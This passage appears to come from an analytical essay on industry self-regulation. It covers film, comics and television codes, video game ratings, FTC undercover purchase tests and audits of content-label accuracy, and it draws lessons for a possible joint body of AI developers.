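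The effect on production was clearest for X, the adults-only rating. The association had not registered X as a trademark, so pornographers put it on their own films. *Midnight Cowboy* won the best picture Oscar for 1969 with an X, but the letter soon came to mean pornography. Many newspapers refused advertisements for X films and many theater chains refused to book them, so studios began requiring in directors' contracts that the finished film earn an R, the next rating down. Directors cut scenes until it did.

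In 1990 the association tried to rescue serious adult films by replacing X with a trademarked rating, NC-17. Many theatres, newspapers and video shops treated NC-17 as they had treated X. *Showgirls* (1995), the widest NC-17 release, lost money in theatres, though bad reviews would have hurt it under any rating. Four years later Warner Bros. covered parts of an orgy in Stanley Kubrick's *Eyes Wide Shut* with digital figures to get an R rating.

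Studios also changed films to avoid the mildest rating, G (general audiences), because many producers thought it put off older children. The makers of *Popeye* (1980) added a swear word for this reason. A label that shops and theatres act on will change products, though not always in the way parents wanted.

According to figures Piepenburg cites, films open to all ages earned an average of $67 million in American theatres between 2000 and 2011, against $34 million for films rated R or NC-17. The gap overstates the financial incentive to cut a film for a lower rating, because the two groups also differ in budget and subject.

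### Comics and the wholesalers

In 1948, as local governments were banning crime comics, some comic-book publishers made the industry's first of two attempts at self-regulation. They formed an association with a six-point code, reviewers and a seal. Only 12 major publishers joined, and they produced about a third of all comics. Dell, the largest publisher, had no crime titles and stayed out. Its vice-president later told senators that a shared seal would have lent Dell's good name to the crime publishers. Other firms left for similar reasons, and some left because they did not want to meet the standard. By 1950 the association had stopped reviewing comics, but the remaining members went on printing the seal. This was a case of the adverse selection that Lenox describes.

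The second attempt followed Senate hearings in the spring of 1954. In their report, published in March 1955, the senators rejected government censorship and put the responsibility on the industry (Library of Congress, 2022). They also warned that other means would be found if the industry failed. By then, publishers had formed a new association and adopted a stricter code of 41 provisions, with a former magistrate in charge and every comic reviewed before printing.

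The new seal mattered because wholesalers would not carry comics without it. The historian Nyberg calls the wholesalers the code's "enforcement arm". A large city newsstand might sell 600 to 1,000 titles, too many for a dealer or wholesaler to read, so they relied on the seal. William Gaines, whose EC Comics specialised in horror, at first refused to join the code. In September 1954 he dropped his horror and crime titles anyway, at a loss he put at $250,000 a year, according to *Operation Clean Up* (2013). He joined after finding that wholesalers would not handle his new titles without the seal. He resigned in October 1955 after a dispute with the reviewers over a story, gave up comic books and concentrated on *Mad*, which as a magazine fell outside the code.

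Wholesalers made exceptions for Dell and Classics Illustrated, carrying both without a seal, presumably because nobody was complaining about Disney characters or abridged novels. Dell's decision not to join also goes against the prediction that the largest firms join first. Its reputation was already better than the industry's, so it had nothing to gain from membership.

Congress lost interest after 1955, but the code stayed in force for decades, as the models predict for a scheme with a gatekeeper. The association could relax it for a large member. In 1971 Marvel published three *Spider-Man* issues about drug abuse without the seal, after the association had refused permission. The other publishers reprimanded Marvel at a special meeting, accepted its promise to follow the code, and then rewrote the rules to allow such stories.

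The code weakened once publishers had another way to reach readers. From the 1970s, new distributors took orders directly from specialist comic shops, which sold comics without a seal. New publishers could ignore the code, and existing members set up separate lines for the shops. DC went on publishing *Swamp Thing* after the reviewers refused it a seal in 1984. As comics disappeared from ordinary newsstands, the wholesalers' refusal to carry comics without a seal mattered less. Marvel left in 2001, and DC and Archie, the last members, left in 2011. By 2010 some publishers were again printing the seal on comics they had not submitted for review, as their predecessors had done sixty years earlier.

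Nyberg cautions against blaming the comics code for every publisher that closed in the 1950s. Publishers were also losing readers to television and had distribution problems.

### Television's seal

American broadcasters had written codes for radio since the 1920s, mostly without effect. In 1926, when a legal ruling left the airwaves unregulated and stations were interfering with each other's signals, the broadcasters' association asked all 536 stations to sign a promise to keep to their assigned wavelengths and hours. Only 150 replied. MacCarthy (1995), in *Broadcast Self-Regulation*, blames the incentives, since keeping the promise would have put some stations out of business. Congress settled the matter with a law in 1927.

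One radio code did have an effect. In 1939 the association barred stations from selling airtime for controversial opinions and set up a committee to enforce the rule. Father Charles Coughlin, a priest with a large national audience, had been buying airtime for his political broadcasts, and about a year later he was off the air. Stations were much more willing to restrict an outside speaker than to restrain themselves.

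The Television Code followed in 1952, soon after a senator proposed a national board to report on programmes. Congress held its first hearing on television that year and chose not to act, partly because of the new code, according to History Matters, a teaching site on American history. The National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters' *The Television Code* (1952) let stations in good standing display a Seal of Good Practice, and the penalty for a serious breach was losing it. Viewers could watch a station just as easily without the seal, and stations reached them directly, without a wholesaler or theatre.

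Only the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which renewed station licences, could shut a station down, so broadcasters changed their rules as officials' attitudes changed. Anderson compared successive versions of the radio and television codes and found that most changes came in response to criticism from government and the public. In 1975 the association reserved the first hour of network evening programmes, and the hour before it, for family viewing. Lerner (2017) judges that the federal government's interest mattered more than public concern. In 1976 a federal judge found that official pressure had made the policy unconstitutional, though an appeals court later set the ruling aside.

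The code gave regulators a reason not to regulate. In 1974 the FCC declined to limit advertising in children's programmes because it considered the industry's own limit of nine and a half minutes an hour sufficient. But when the FCC proposed in 1963 to make the industry's limits on advertising time compulsory for every station, broadcasters appealed to Congress. The House passed a bill to stop the FCC, which then dropped the proposal. The broadcasters' own association had written the limits, so they were presumably objecting to losing the freedom to break them or opt out.

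It is hard to say how much the code changed what viewers saw. The networks had their own standards departments (Museum of Broadcast Communications, *Ethics and Television*), which might have removed much of the same material without a code.

The limits on advertising eventually led to the end of the code. In 1979 the US government sued the association under antitrust law, arguing that its rules restricted the supply of advertising time and competition over its format. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) describes three kinds of rule at issue: limits on the minutes of advertising per hour; limits on the number of advertisements in a row and of interruptions to a programme; and a ban on promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. On 3 March 1982 Greene, in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, held the rule on two products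 illegal in itself, regardless of its benefits, and left the others for trial. The association settled in July and agreed to drop all three.

The settlement left the rules on violence, sex and children's programmes untouched, but the association had abandoned the whole code by early 1983. If the government was right about the advertising limits, they had made broadcasters as a group more money by keeping advertising time scarce and so raising its price. The programme rules brought in no such income. A joint body set up by competing AI developers could face a similar legal challenge, since rules that restrict output can be illegal even when they have a public purpose.

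### What sponsors would enforce

Advertisers paid for nearly all of American television, but they used their power mostly to protect their own interests, not to enforce the television code. In 1959 a gas industry association sponsored a television play about the Nuremberg trials, and the network removed references to gas chambers from it. A sponsor could protect its product in the programme it paid for, but it had little reason to police other programmes.

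Sponsors could also block a rule. Cigarette commercials brought in ten percent of all broadcast advertising revenue in the 1960s, and MacCarthy reports that this kept the code from restricting them, even as evidence about smoking mounted. Congress then banned them from the air. Moderate limits in the code might have prevented the ban if adopted in time, but each station would have lost income immediately to avoid a law that might never pass.

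A single advertiser also could not shut out a broadcaster the way a comics wholesaler could shut out a publisher. The commercial networks took in more than $3.2 billion from advertising in 1977, according to the Justice Department's complaint in the antitrust case. When one sponsor withdrew, the network could offer the time to others. A boycott would have needed many sponsors to act together.

### Causes that moved together

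Setting the periods side by side makes it easier to separate the threat of law from the power to refuse a product.

| Scheme and period | Who refused products | Threat of law | What members did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film code, 1930–33 | Nobody consistently | High | Cooperated when it suited them |
| Film code, 1934–48 | Studio-owned theatres | High, then lower | Nearly all complied |
| Film code, 1950s–1968 | Fewer and fewer theatres | Falling until 1968 | Released some films without a seal |
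| Film ratings, from 1968 | Theatre chains and newspapers | High, then low | Submitted films and cut them to fit |
| Comics code, 1948–54 | Nobody | High | Left, or kept the seal without review |
| Comics code, 1954–1970s | Wholesalers | High, then low | Nearly all complied |
| Comics code, 1980s–2011 | Wholesalers, but shops offered a way round | Low | Drifted away |
| Television code, 1952–83 | Nobody | Rose and fell | Revised the rules after criticism |

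Films in 1930–33 and comics in 1948–54 faced a strong threat of legislation, yet compliance with their codes was poor. Compliance stayed high for films in the 1940s and comics in the 1960s, when the threat had faded but theatres and wholesalers still refused unapproved products. This suggests that the codes lasted because of these gatekeepers. The threat may still have mattered, because in every case the gatekeepers began refusing products while politicians or campaigners were pressing hard.

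The comparison has only a few cases, and more than one thing changed in each. Within a few months in 1934, the film industry gained a new reviewer and a new appeals process, faced a boycott, and had a closed theatre market, while the president was willing to regulate. The second comics code differed from the first in its text and staff as well as in its wholesalers. We therefore cannot know what would have happened if only one of these had changed.

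These cases are also a biased sample. Historians write about codes that shaped famous films and comics, and few people remember the broadcasters' code of 1928, which "not only had no teeth, but very soft gums", according to a verdict MacCarthy quotes. A full count of trade association codes would probably include many more like that one, so the famous cases make self-regulation look more effective than it usually was. They may also make gatekeepers look more necessary than they are, because historians would have had little to write about a code that members quietly kept without an enforcer.

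## Games, music and film tickets: what undercover buyers found

Games, music and films can be compared more closely than the film, comics and television codes, which ran in different decades and faced different opponents. From 2000 to 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent teenagers into shops and theatres to try to buy things that each industry's own label marked as unsuitable for them or as explicit. The three industries answered to the same Congress, and many shops sold games, CDs and films side by side. Their labeling schemes differed a good deal, and the game industry's was the newest.

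### Two rating systems for games

On 9 December 1993 Senators Lieberman and Kohl held a hearing on violence and sex in video games. The console maker Sega had been rating its own games since September through a board of outside experts under Arthur Pober, an educational psychologist. Nintendo, its main rival, refused to join any group that Sega had created, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *The Ratings Game, Part 3*. Nintendo gave way on the day of the hearing, when the two companies and the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, announced an agreement in principle on a common system. The idea of ratings predated the threat of a law, but the two largest firms joined the same scheme only because of that threat.

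The agreement nearly collapsed a month later. At a meeting during a Las Vegas trade show, some publishers shouted about censorship and wanted to dare the senators to pass a law that the courts might well strike down. Jack Heistand, an executive at the publisher Electronic Arts, then gathered a much smaller group: the five console makers, his own company and Acclaim, which published the fighting game *Mortal Kombat*. They promised that every game shipped after 31 October 1994 would carry a rating. In April they founded a new trade association, whose dozen members accounted for about 60 percent of the industry's sales.

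The bill that threatened the game companies was fairly mild. The U.S. Senate's *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* would have created a five-member commission to spend a year helping the industry design a voluntary system. Only after that year could the commission have written rules, and those rules could only have required makers and sellers to inform buyers about violence and sex. The commission would have closed by the end of 1996. The bill also offered the companies an antitrust exemption while they worked out joint guidelines, provided they didn't boycott anyone. The companies therefore went to a lot of trouble to avoid a law that would have cost them little directly. Perhaps they feared what a later Congress would add, or disliked federal officials judging games at all.

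According to Martin's *An Alternative to Government Regulation and Censorship*, Lieberman said a credible private system had to have sanctions, give as much information as possible about the reasons for a rating, and apply tough, conservative standards. At a hearing on 29 July 1994, he said that he and Kohl would drop their bill once the ratings began. *Rating System Gets 2 Senators' Votes*, in Supermarket News, covered the hearing for grocers, who rented out games. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) opened that September under Pober.

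A publisher sent the ESRB a videotape of 30 to 40 minutes containing the most extreme material in the game. Three trained reviewers with no ties to the industry watched it and chose one of five ratings, which ranged from Early Childhood to Adults Only (AO). AO was for players 18 and over, and Mature (M) was for players 17 and over. The publisher could appeal the rating. A week before release, the board checked the finished game against the tape.

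Makers of computer games did not want to take part in this. Their players were older, and the makers expected a panel of parents and educators to judge every game by whether it suited children. They also objected to an organisation controlled by the console companies, some of which were their competitors. The Software Publishers Association therefore set up the Recreational Software Advisory Council (RSAC), with a lawyer from the game publisher LucasArts as its first president. Publishers filled in a questionnaire about their own game, and RSAC turned the answers into scores from 0 to 4 for violence, sex and nudity, and language, without recommending an age.

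RSAC also had checks and sanctions, according to Martin. Publishers signed a contract to answer accurately, and RSAC sampled registered titles every month. It could fine a publisher up to $10,000 for wilful misrepresentation and might require a recall. By the time Martin wrote, RSAC had rated more than 500 titles, only two companies had asked for an appeal, and nobody had sued for misrepresentation. This record is consistent with either honest labeling or weak checking.

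The two systems differed less than the senators thought, because both bodies depended on companies to disclose their worst material. The ESRB had outsiders judge the content, but the publisher chose what went on the tape.

### Why one system became compulsory

Anyone could write and sell a program for a personal computer, but a game would run on a console only if its publisher had a licence from the console's maker. Heistand's group understood from the start that this let the console makers impose ratings on everyone else by refusing unrated games.

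Sony's decision mattered most. In *Part 4* of an oral history that the ESRB commissioned (Harris, 2020), former Sony lawyer Riley Russell recalls that Sony required an ESRB rating for every PlayStation game because the computer publishers would accept only self-rating. Sony was then a newcomer with an uncertain future. It wanted edgier games for an older audience and also wanted families to trust the console, and ratings helped it do both. The PlayStation went on to outsell Sega's rival console by more than ten to one, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *The Ratings Game, Part 4* (2021), so a rule that Sony had adopted for commercial reasons came to cover much of the market.

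Shops closed much of the remaining gap. In early 1995 Wal-Mart and Toys "R" Us announced that they would stop selling unrated titles, and other large retailers followed. They seem to have accepted either label, since Martin describes their policy as supporting both systems. Computer game publishers that wanted to sell through Wal-Mart needed a rating from either system, while console publishers needed one from the ESRB.

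RSAC covered only computer games. The Escapist, a games magazine, dates RSAC's end to 1999 and blames the PlayStation's popularity for making it irrelevant. This is weaker evidence against self-rating than it may appear, because RSAC lost for lack of a console maker's backing, and nobody seems to have caught its members lying.

After Congress made it a crime in early 1996 to show indecent material to minors online, RSAC adapted its questionnaire for websites and offered it free. Microsoft built the scores into Internet Explorer 3.0, so that parents could set a limit for each category and protect it with a password. More than 40,000 sites rated themselves in the first eighteen months. But no service provider or browser company required sites to have a rating to reach the public. Parents could choose to block every unrated site, and news organisations, which did not want to rate hundreds of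 stories a day, called even that option censorship. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency law in June 1997, which removed the most immediate legal reason for a site to take part. Stephen Balkam, who ran RSAC, had written that January that trade associations can justify paying for rigorous self-policing only under "a very real and potent threat" of legislation that is as bad or worse.

The ESRB's history doesn't quite fit Balkam's rule. Don James of Nintendo doesn't remember the government ever calling off its threat, only that it "slowly sort of just ebbed away". Lieberman still held occasional press events about the ratings, according to Sega Saturn Shiro's *Former U.S. Sen. Byron Dorgan on the Night Trap Hearing* (2026), but relations with the industry had calmed and become routine. Use of the ESRB's ratings rose during those years because licences and shelf space sustained the scheme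 after the threat that started it had faded.

Ratings were also useful to publishers. Sega had withdrawn *Night Trap*, one of the two games at the centre of the hearing, when its notoriety became a liability. About a year after the hearing, the game was back on sale with an M rating.

### Hot Coffee

In 2005 the ESRB had to punish Take-Two, one of its largest publishers, over *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, which was rated M. Developers at Rockstar Games had left an unfinished interactive sex scene on the disc, locked so that players could not reach it. Outsiders wrote a program, nicknamed "Hot Coffee", that unlocked the scene on computers, and console players later found ways to unlock it too.

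On 20 July the ESRB (2005) revoked the M rating and told Rockstar to have shops stop selling the game. Rockstar had to offer retailers new AO stickers or replacement copies without the scene, and to give PC players a patch that disabled the unlocking program. Rockstar said it had never meant anyone to see the material. In response, the board began requiring publishers to submit all relevant material on the disc, even if players could not reach it, or remove it.

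The M and AO ratings are one year of age apart, and the commercial difference between them came entirely from retailers. IEMA, the trade association whose members made about 75 percent of American game sales, said in its *Retail Reaction Statement to Violent Video Game Recall* (2005) that its members would stop selling the game immediately and generally did not carry AO titles. It added that several retailers outside the association planned to keep selling the game. GameStop, the largest specialist chain, followed Best Buy, Wal-Mart, Target and Circuit City in removing it, and wrote off $1.1 million of used copies, according to GameSpot's *Take-Two tanks on Wall Street* (2005). Take-Two (2005) stopped making the existing version and lowered its forecasts for the year. Its shares fell almost 5 percent in a day, and the company later put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million.

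The official penalties were small by comparison. When the FTC settled with Take-Two and Rockstar the following year, the companies agreed to disclose such content in future and faced fines of up to $11,000 for each later violation. The FTC treated the M on the box as an advertising claim and charged the companies with deceiving buyers, which the rating scheme could not do itself. A company can therefore break the law by mislabeling a product, even if the label is voluntary.

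Patricia Vance, who has run the ESRB since 2002, told GamesIndustry.biz in *The ESRB* that she regards the episode as a fairly proud moment because the system worked. The sanction did work, in that it was large enough to deter a publisher even if the chance of detection was low. But neither the videotape nor the check before release had revealed the scene, and the board learned of it only because hobbyists took the game apart and published what they found. According to Axios' *Video game ratings chief reflects on her wild, 20-year ride* (2022), the ESRB later threatened fines of up to $1 million for concealing content, which increased the penalty without making hidden content much easier to find.

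### The music label

Music has no rating board. Each record company decides whether to put the Parental Advisory label on an album, and the label indicates only that the lyrics are explicit. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) explains that the industry has never defined the label to mean that a recording is unsuitable for any particular age. Sony was the only big company that added the reason for the label, such as strong language or sexual content.

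A shop assistant who sells a labeled album to a 14-year-old therefore breaks no rule of the scheme. But of seven large music retailers that the FTC asked in 2009, Wal-Mart stocked no labeled albums, and Kmart and Borders had policies against selling them to children under 17. The FTC's teenage buyers found labeled albums as easy to buy at Kmart and Borders as anywhere else.

Shops may still have influenced the recordings. The 2008 year-end chart of the 200 best-selling albums included 42 with the label, and record companies had released edited versions of 38 of them. Edited versions made up almost a quarter of those albums' sales. Wal-Mart refused to stock explicit versions, which gave companies a good reason to make edited ones, though parents who preferred edited versions would also have given them a reason.

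### The undercover tests

The FTC's contractor recruited 13- to 16-year-olds and sent them, without a parent, to try to buy an M-rated game, a ticket to an R-rated film or a labeled CD. Under-17s need a parent or adult guardian with them to see an R-rated film. The FTC added R-rated DVDs in 2003 and unrated DVDs in 2006. The unrated DVDs were home versions of R-rated films, often with footage that the studio had cut to get the R. The 2003 round covered 899 theatres and stores in 39 states (FTC). In later rounds the number of visits to each chain depended on its market share.

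The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the teenager succeeded.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 85 | 78 | 69 | 42 | 20 | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| R-rated film tickets | 46 | 48 | 36 | 39 | 35 | 28 | 33 | 24 |
| CDs with the advisory label | 85 | 90 | 83 | 76 | 56 | 72 | 64 | 47 |
| R-rated DVDs | – | – | 81 | 71 | 47 | 54 | 38 | 30 |
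| Unrated DVDs | – | – | – | 71 | 51 | 58 | 47 | 30 |

Six years after the ESRB opened, game shops were no better than music shops at turning away underage buyers. Every console game had a rating on its box, but a 13-year-old could still buy an M-rated game five times out of six. Console makers could keep unrated games off the market, but they had no control over cashiers.

The share of children who were able to buy a game then fell in every round until 2008 and reached 13 percent in 2010–11. Theatres, which already had decades of practice with film ratings, began with a much better record and improved much less. Music improved most slowly of the products sold in shops. The share of teenagers who were able to buy a CD rose from 56 percent in 2008 to 72 percent in 2009, a larger increase than chance would explain.

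Small changes in the table mean little. The 2010–11 round included about 280 attempts to buy games, so chance alone could shift the games figure by about four points either way, and the rise in ticket sales from 28 to 33 percent was not statistically significant. A separate test does support the overall level for games, however. In 2010 the Parents Television Council, a campaign group critical of the industry, sent its own shoppers aged 12 to 16 to 109 stores, and 21 stores (19 percent) sold them an M-rated game. GamesRadar's *Parents TV Council criticizes 'abysmal' ESRB retail compliance* notes that the FTC had found about 20 percent the year before, though the council and the FTC disagreed about whether that rate was good.

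### Different products at the same counter

Shops that sold several of these products allow a closer comparison, because the company, staff and customers are largely the same. The FTC reported these percentages of successful purchase attempts at four chains in the winter of 2010–11.

| Chain | M-rated games | R-rated DVDs | Unrated DVDs | Labeled CDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 8 | 61 | 76 | 77 |
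| Best Buy | 16 | 32 | 30 | 59 |
| Kmart | 10 | 35 | 38 | 29 |
| Walmart | 20 | 27 | 30 | Did not stock them |

The contrast was even sharper at Target in 2012. According to the FTC, it refused all 37 attempts to buy an M-rated game but allowed 51 percent of attempts to buy an R-rated DVD. Both labels set 17 as the age at which a customer no longer needs a parent. Target may still have sold M-rated games to children occasionally, since a chain that did so up to about 8 percent of the time could have refused all 37 attempts by chance. But chance can't explain a 51-point gap, and neither can general carelessness about selling to children, because Target refused to sell them the games.

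Walmart is an exception to this pattern. It was the strictest large seller of R-rated DVDs in 2010–11 and the loosest or joint loosest seller of games, yet its figures for the two were close together. In 2012 it sold M-rated games to 25 percent of undercover buyers, according to Consumerist's *Hey Kids… This Mystery Shopper Report*, and R-rated DVDs to 22 percent. A chain could evidently apply one standard to everything if it wanted to. Target's results show how much a product's own scheme could add to a chain's general policy or replace it.

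When a label depends on a single gatekeeper, sellers can get around it through other outlets, as studios did with unrated DVDs. They cut films to satisfy theatres, but shops would sell unrated versions, so studios restored the cut footage for the DVD and advertised it. Among the twelve best-selling violent R-rated films released in both versions on DVD in 2007, the unrated version outsold the rated one by about eight to one on average. In response to FTC criticism, the studios' association required packages and print advertisements to state the original rating. It did not require studios to submit the new version for a rating, which would have cost little.

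### Why games improved most

Publicity from the tests probably helped reduce sales to children. Vance called the early results a strong wake-up call for the game industry, and by 2008 the FTC was publishing figures for each chain by name. Publicity could explain why these sales fell for every product, but it cannot explain why Target did so much better with games than with DVDs, since the same press releases named it for both.

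The chains' own systems better explain that gap. By 2009 all eight large game retailers that the FTC asked had a policy against selling M-rated games to under-17s, and seven had programmed their registers to prompt cashiers for photo identification when a customer bought one. Most belonged to the ESRB's Retail Council, whose members agree to two rounds of undercover audits a year. The ESRB had in effect copied the FTC's method and applied it more often, and the results went to the retailers. Vance gives the council much of the credit. She has an obvious interest in doing so, but the retailers' association also mentioned the council, alongside the retailers' own efforts.

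A test of 406 game shops in the winter of 2005–06 supports this explanation. National chains sold M-rated games to 35 percent of the teenagers, and local and regional shops sold to 63 percent (FTC). Shop assistants asked the shopper's age 55 percent of the time in the national chains and 35 percent in the others. The games carried the same ratings in all the shops. But the national chains had head offices that could change the registers or training manuals in every shop at once, and they had more to lose from bad publicity.

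Legislation is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. In 2005 California banned the sale of certain violent games to anyone under 18 and required a large "18" sticker on them. The industry sued, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in June 2011 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The law covered games but not films or music, so unlike publicity it could explain why games pulled ahead. The timing also fits, since sales to children fell from 69 percent in 2003 to 42 percent in the winter after California acted, then halved by 2008.

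The case also made good test results useful to game retailers. In April 2011, before the court ruled, the Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the retailers' group challenging the law, cited the latest FTC figures as proof that the law was unnecessary. In his opinion for the court, Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that the ESRB system did much to stop minors from buying seriously violent games on their own (ESRB). Refused sales had strengthened the industry's argument, and no comparable case was pending over DVDs.

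If the threat alone had kept cashiers strict, game sales to children should have risen once it ended. The 2012 test, about a year after the ruling, found the same 13 percent as before. This is some evidence that registers and audits outlast the threat that prompts them, but it is thin because it comes from one round so soon after the ruling. The FTC has published no later rounds. The ESRB's *UPDATE Fall 2019* (Jay, 2019) reports that the Retail Council's own audits were still running in 2019 and that enforcement was high, but these are the industry's figures about itself.

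DVDs complicate the argument for law. The share of teenagers who were able to buy R-rated DVDs fell from 81 percent in 2003 to 30 percent in 2012, without any state law of this kind. That is a drop of 51 points, compared with 56 for games. Game sales to teenagers fell sooner and further, so the legal threat may have mattered mainly for speed. The most reasonable reading is that prompts and audits reduced sales at the counter, legal danger gave game chains a stronger reason to adopt them early, and steady outside testing pushed every seller to improve.

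### Promises about advertising

The FTC also examined whether companies advertised products to children despite their own warning labels. In 2000 it found that all three industries did so routinely. By December 2001 the film and game industries had made what the FTC (2001) called commendable progress, but the recording industry had not changed its practice.

The ESRB had the strictest rules. Publishers could not advertise M-rated games on television programmes where under-17s made up 35 percent or more of the audience, or in magazines and on websites where they made up 45 percent, and the board fined those who did. But the FTC suggested in its 2007 report that the ESRB was not adequately enforcing the website limit (FTC). Publishers had advertised all 20 of the M-rated games the FTC examined for 2006 on sites popular with under-17s. For 2008, they had done so for 8 out of 20. The improvement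 followed public criticism from the FTC, an outside body that had read the companies' marketing plans as well as their rules.

The film studios had promised not to aim violent R-rated films at children, and the FTC found no plans to do so for the R-rated films it reviewed in 2009. For films rated PG-13, which warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13, the studios' association judged marketing to children case by case. A children's advertising watchdog referred 15 PG-13 films to the association after finding their advertisements on children's television, and the association ruled that 14 of the placements were appropriate. When one studio found in its research that many parents thought a film too violent for their children, the proposed response was to test advertisements with less action and more jokes.

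Record companies had not promised to keep advertisements for labeled albums away from children, but they had said that they would show the label in advertisements. The FTC found the label in half of the television advertisements it checked in 2009, and could read it on only a fifth of official artist and company websites.

### What the tests left out

The teenagers in the tests tried once at each shop, but a determined child could try several shops. If each shop sells 13 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, a child who visits five shops has about an even chance of getting the game, since 1 − 0.87⁵ is roughly 0.5. A child who knew which chains were lax would have better odds, and one with an older friend could ask the friend to buy it.

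The tests also ended as shopping was moving online. In 2009 the FTC checked six retailers' websites and found that all six let customers pay for an M-rated game with a gift card, which children could buy with cash. Three asked buyers to confirm their age, but a child could lie. The ESRB had rated few mobile phone games, and AT&T, Sprint and Verizon showed no ratings for their games. Apple used its own age categories. Much of the later growth in games came through these channels, which have no cashiers for undercover teenagers to test, so the enforcement record in the table covers a shrinking part of the market.

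The number of downloadable games also changed how the ESRB rates them. Its staff recall in ESRB's *Part 7* that it built an automated system for most digital titles and kept human reviewers for cases that need closer attention. Publishers answer a questionnaire and software assigns the rating. Most ratings now come from this method, which the senators disliked when RSAC used it, and online stores act as gatekeepers.

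A refused sale is evidence that a store complied, but not that the child was better off without the game. According to The Digital Antiquarian's reading of the literature, most psychologists who study violent games think they make young people more aggressive, and a sizeable minority think they do not. The FTC's programme did not try to measure this effect. The undercover shoppers also did not check whether games were rated correctly, so even Target's score, the best in the series, is not evidence that the ratings were accurate.

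## Audits of whether the labels were accurate

Researchers have checked the accuracy of labels by watching the programmes, playing the games and recording what apps send over the internet. In most of the errors they report, the label leaves out something the product contains.

### Television networks rating their own programmes

American television ratings began under an explicit threat of government guidelines. In February 1996 Congress gave the industry a year to write voluntary rules for rating sexual, violent and indecent programmes, and to agree to broadcast the ratings. Under the law, reproduced in the FCC's *Excerpts from V-Chip Legislation*, if the FCC found the industry's rules unacceptable, it would appoint a committee of parents, broadcasters, producers, cable operators and public interest groups, and issue guidelines based on the committee's advice. The law did not authorise ratings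 based on political or religious content.

The threat was weaker than it sounded. The committee would have had a year to report. Markey (2026), who wrote the House version of the law and is now a senator, points out that the FCC could not have required anyone to adopt the guidelines. It could only have made distributors transmit ratings that programmes already had.

The industry wrote its own system anyway, starting with age ratings. After advocacy groups and politicians objected, it added letters for violence (V), sexual situations (S), suggestive dialogue (D), strong language (L) and fantasy violence in children's programmes (FV). The revised system started in October 1997, and the FCC accepted it on 13 March 1998. The film, broadcasting and cable associations (the Motion Picture Association, NAB and NCTA) argue in their *Joint Comments* (2026) that the FCC's power to write guidelines lapsed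 that day.

Six months later Kunkel, Farinola and colleagues published *Rating the TV Ratings*, the first large check of how networks were using the system. They examined more than 1,000 hours of programmes on 11 broadcast and cable channels, judging the intensity and context of the material. Kurosaka (1998) reports the main results in *Study*.

| Content | Letter | Programmes with the content but not the letter | Average content of those programmes |
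|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | V | 79% | Five scenes of moderate violence |
| Sexual behaviour | S | 92% | Two scenes of moderate sexual behaviour |
| Sexual dialogue | D | 83% | Nearly four scenes of substantial sexual dialogue |
| Adult language | L | 91% | More than four scenes with adult language |
| Violence in children's programmes | FV | 81% | Not reported |

A V-chip set to block V would therefore have let through about four in five violent programmes. However, not every missing letter broke the rules. The system was voluntary, and NBC had decided not to use the letters at all. A V also signals more intense violence on a TV-14 programme than on a TV-PG one, so a programme rated TV-14 for its dialogue could contain moderate violence and correctly carry no V.

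The same networks assigned age ratings that generally matched the content. The most likely explanation for the difference is money, because advertisers can see from an S label that their commercials will appear next to sexual content, while a TV-PG rating covers a wide range of content.

### The FCC reopens the question

In 2019 the FCC reported to Congress on the industry's monitoring board, which handles complaints about ratings. The Washington Times (2019) listed some of the FCC's criticisms, including that the board had no working phone number. One critic told the paper that the industry should not judge its own ratings.

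The board has since published annual reports and introduced spot checks. Four groups, each with one member from a public interest organisation, review randomly chosen programmes every quarter. The Motion Picture Association, NAB and NCTA report that the checks have led to about two changes a year, which they take as a sign of consistency. But they don't report how many programmes were checked, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

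The associations also point to how few people complain. The TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board (2026) reported receiving 170 messages in the year to September 2025, of which 11 concerned ratings. So few complaints could mean that the ratings are accurate or that few parents have heard of the board.

The FCC reopened the matter on 22 April 2026 with a request for public comment. The FCC (2026) counted 16 organisations on the board, eight of them media companies and four of them trade associations that media companies fund. It asked whether networks and streaming services rate violence and language consistently. It also asked whether programmes rated suitable for young children should carry a notice if they include transgender or nonbinary themes. Most of the argument since then has been about the second question.

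Markey called the proceeding legally baseless and asked the FCC to withdraw it. On 22 September the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, sent a letter defending the idea to 68 House Democrats who opposed it, according to Hearn's *Carr Slams House Democrats Opposed to Alerting Parents to LGBTQ Content* (2026). No decision has followed. In July the TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board updated its *Ratings Best Practices Guidance for Streaming Services* (2026), under which extra labels on subjects such as suicide and smoking are still optional.

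The threat has therefore returned, though its legal basis is doubtful, and it mainly targets a subject that current officials care about. Even if it succeeds, networks could keep omitting the V and S labels as often as before.

### Film ratings that drifted

Nobody outside the film board has defined how much violence belongs in a PG-13 film, so there is no obvious standard for judging whether a rating is accurate. Researchers have instead studied whether the content allowed under each rating has changed over time. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health compared the ratings of 1,906 films released from 1992 to 2003 with descriptions from Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!, two independent websites that catalogue film content. They found that a film released in 2003 had, on average, significantly more violence, sex and profanity than a film with the same rating a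 decade earlier, according to the Harvard Gazette (2004).

The Harvard Crimson's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent* reported that the increases differed by rating. Violence and sex rose in PG films; violence, sex and profanity rose in PG-13 films; and sex and profanity rose in R films. Animated G-rated films were more violent than other G-rated films.

Valenti, who still ran the studios' association, objected that the study ignored changes in what society accepts. This is a fair defence of the board's judgment, but it implies that the standards did drift, so a parent who remembers what PG-13 allowed ten years ago will guess wrong about a new film. A better objection is that the websites' reviewers may have changed too. If they grew stricter over the decade, films would seem to have become worse when they hadn't.

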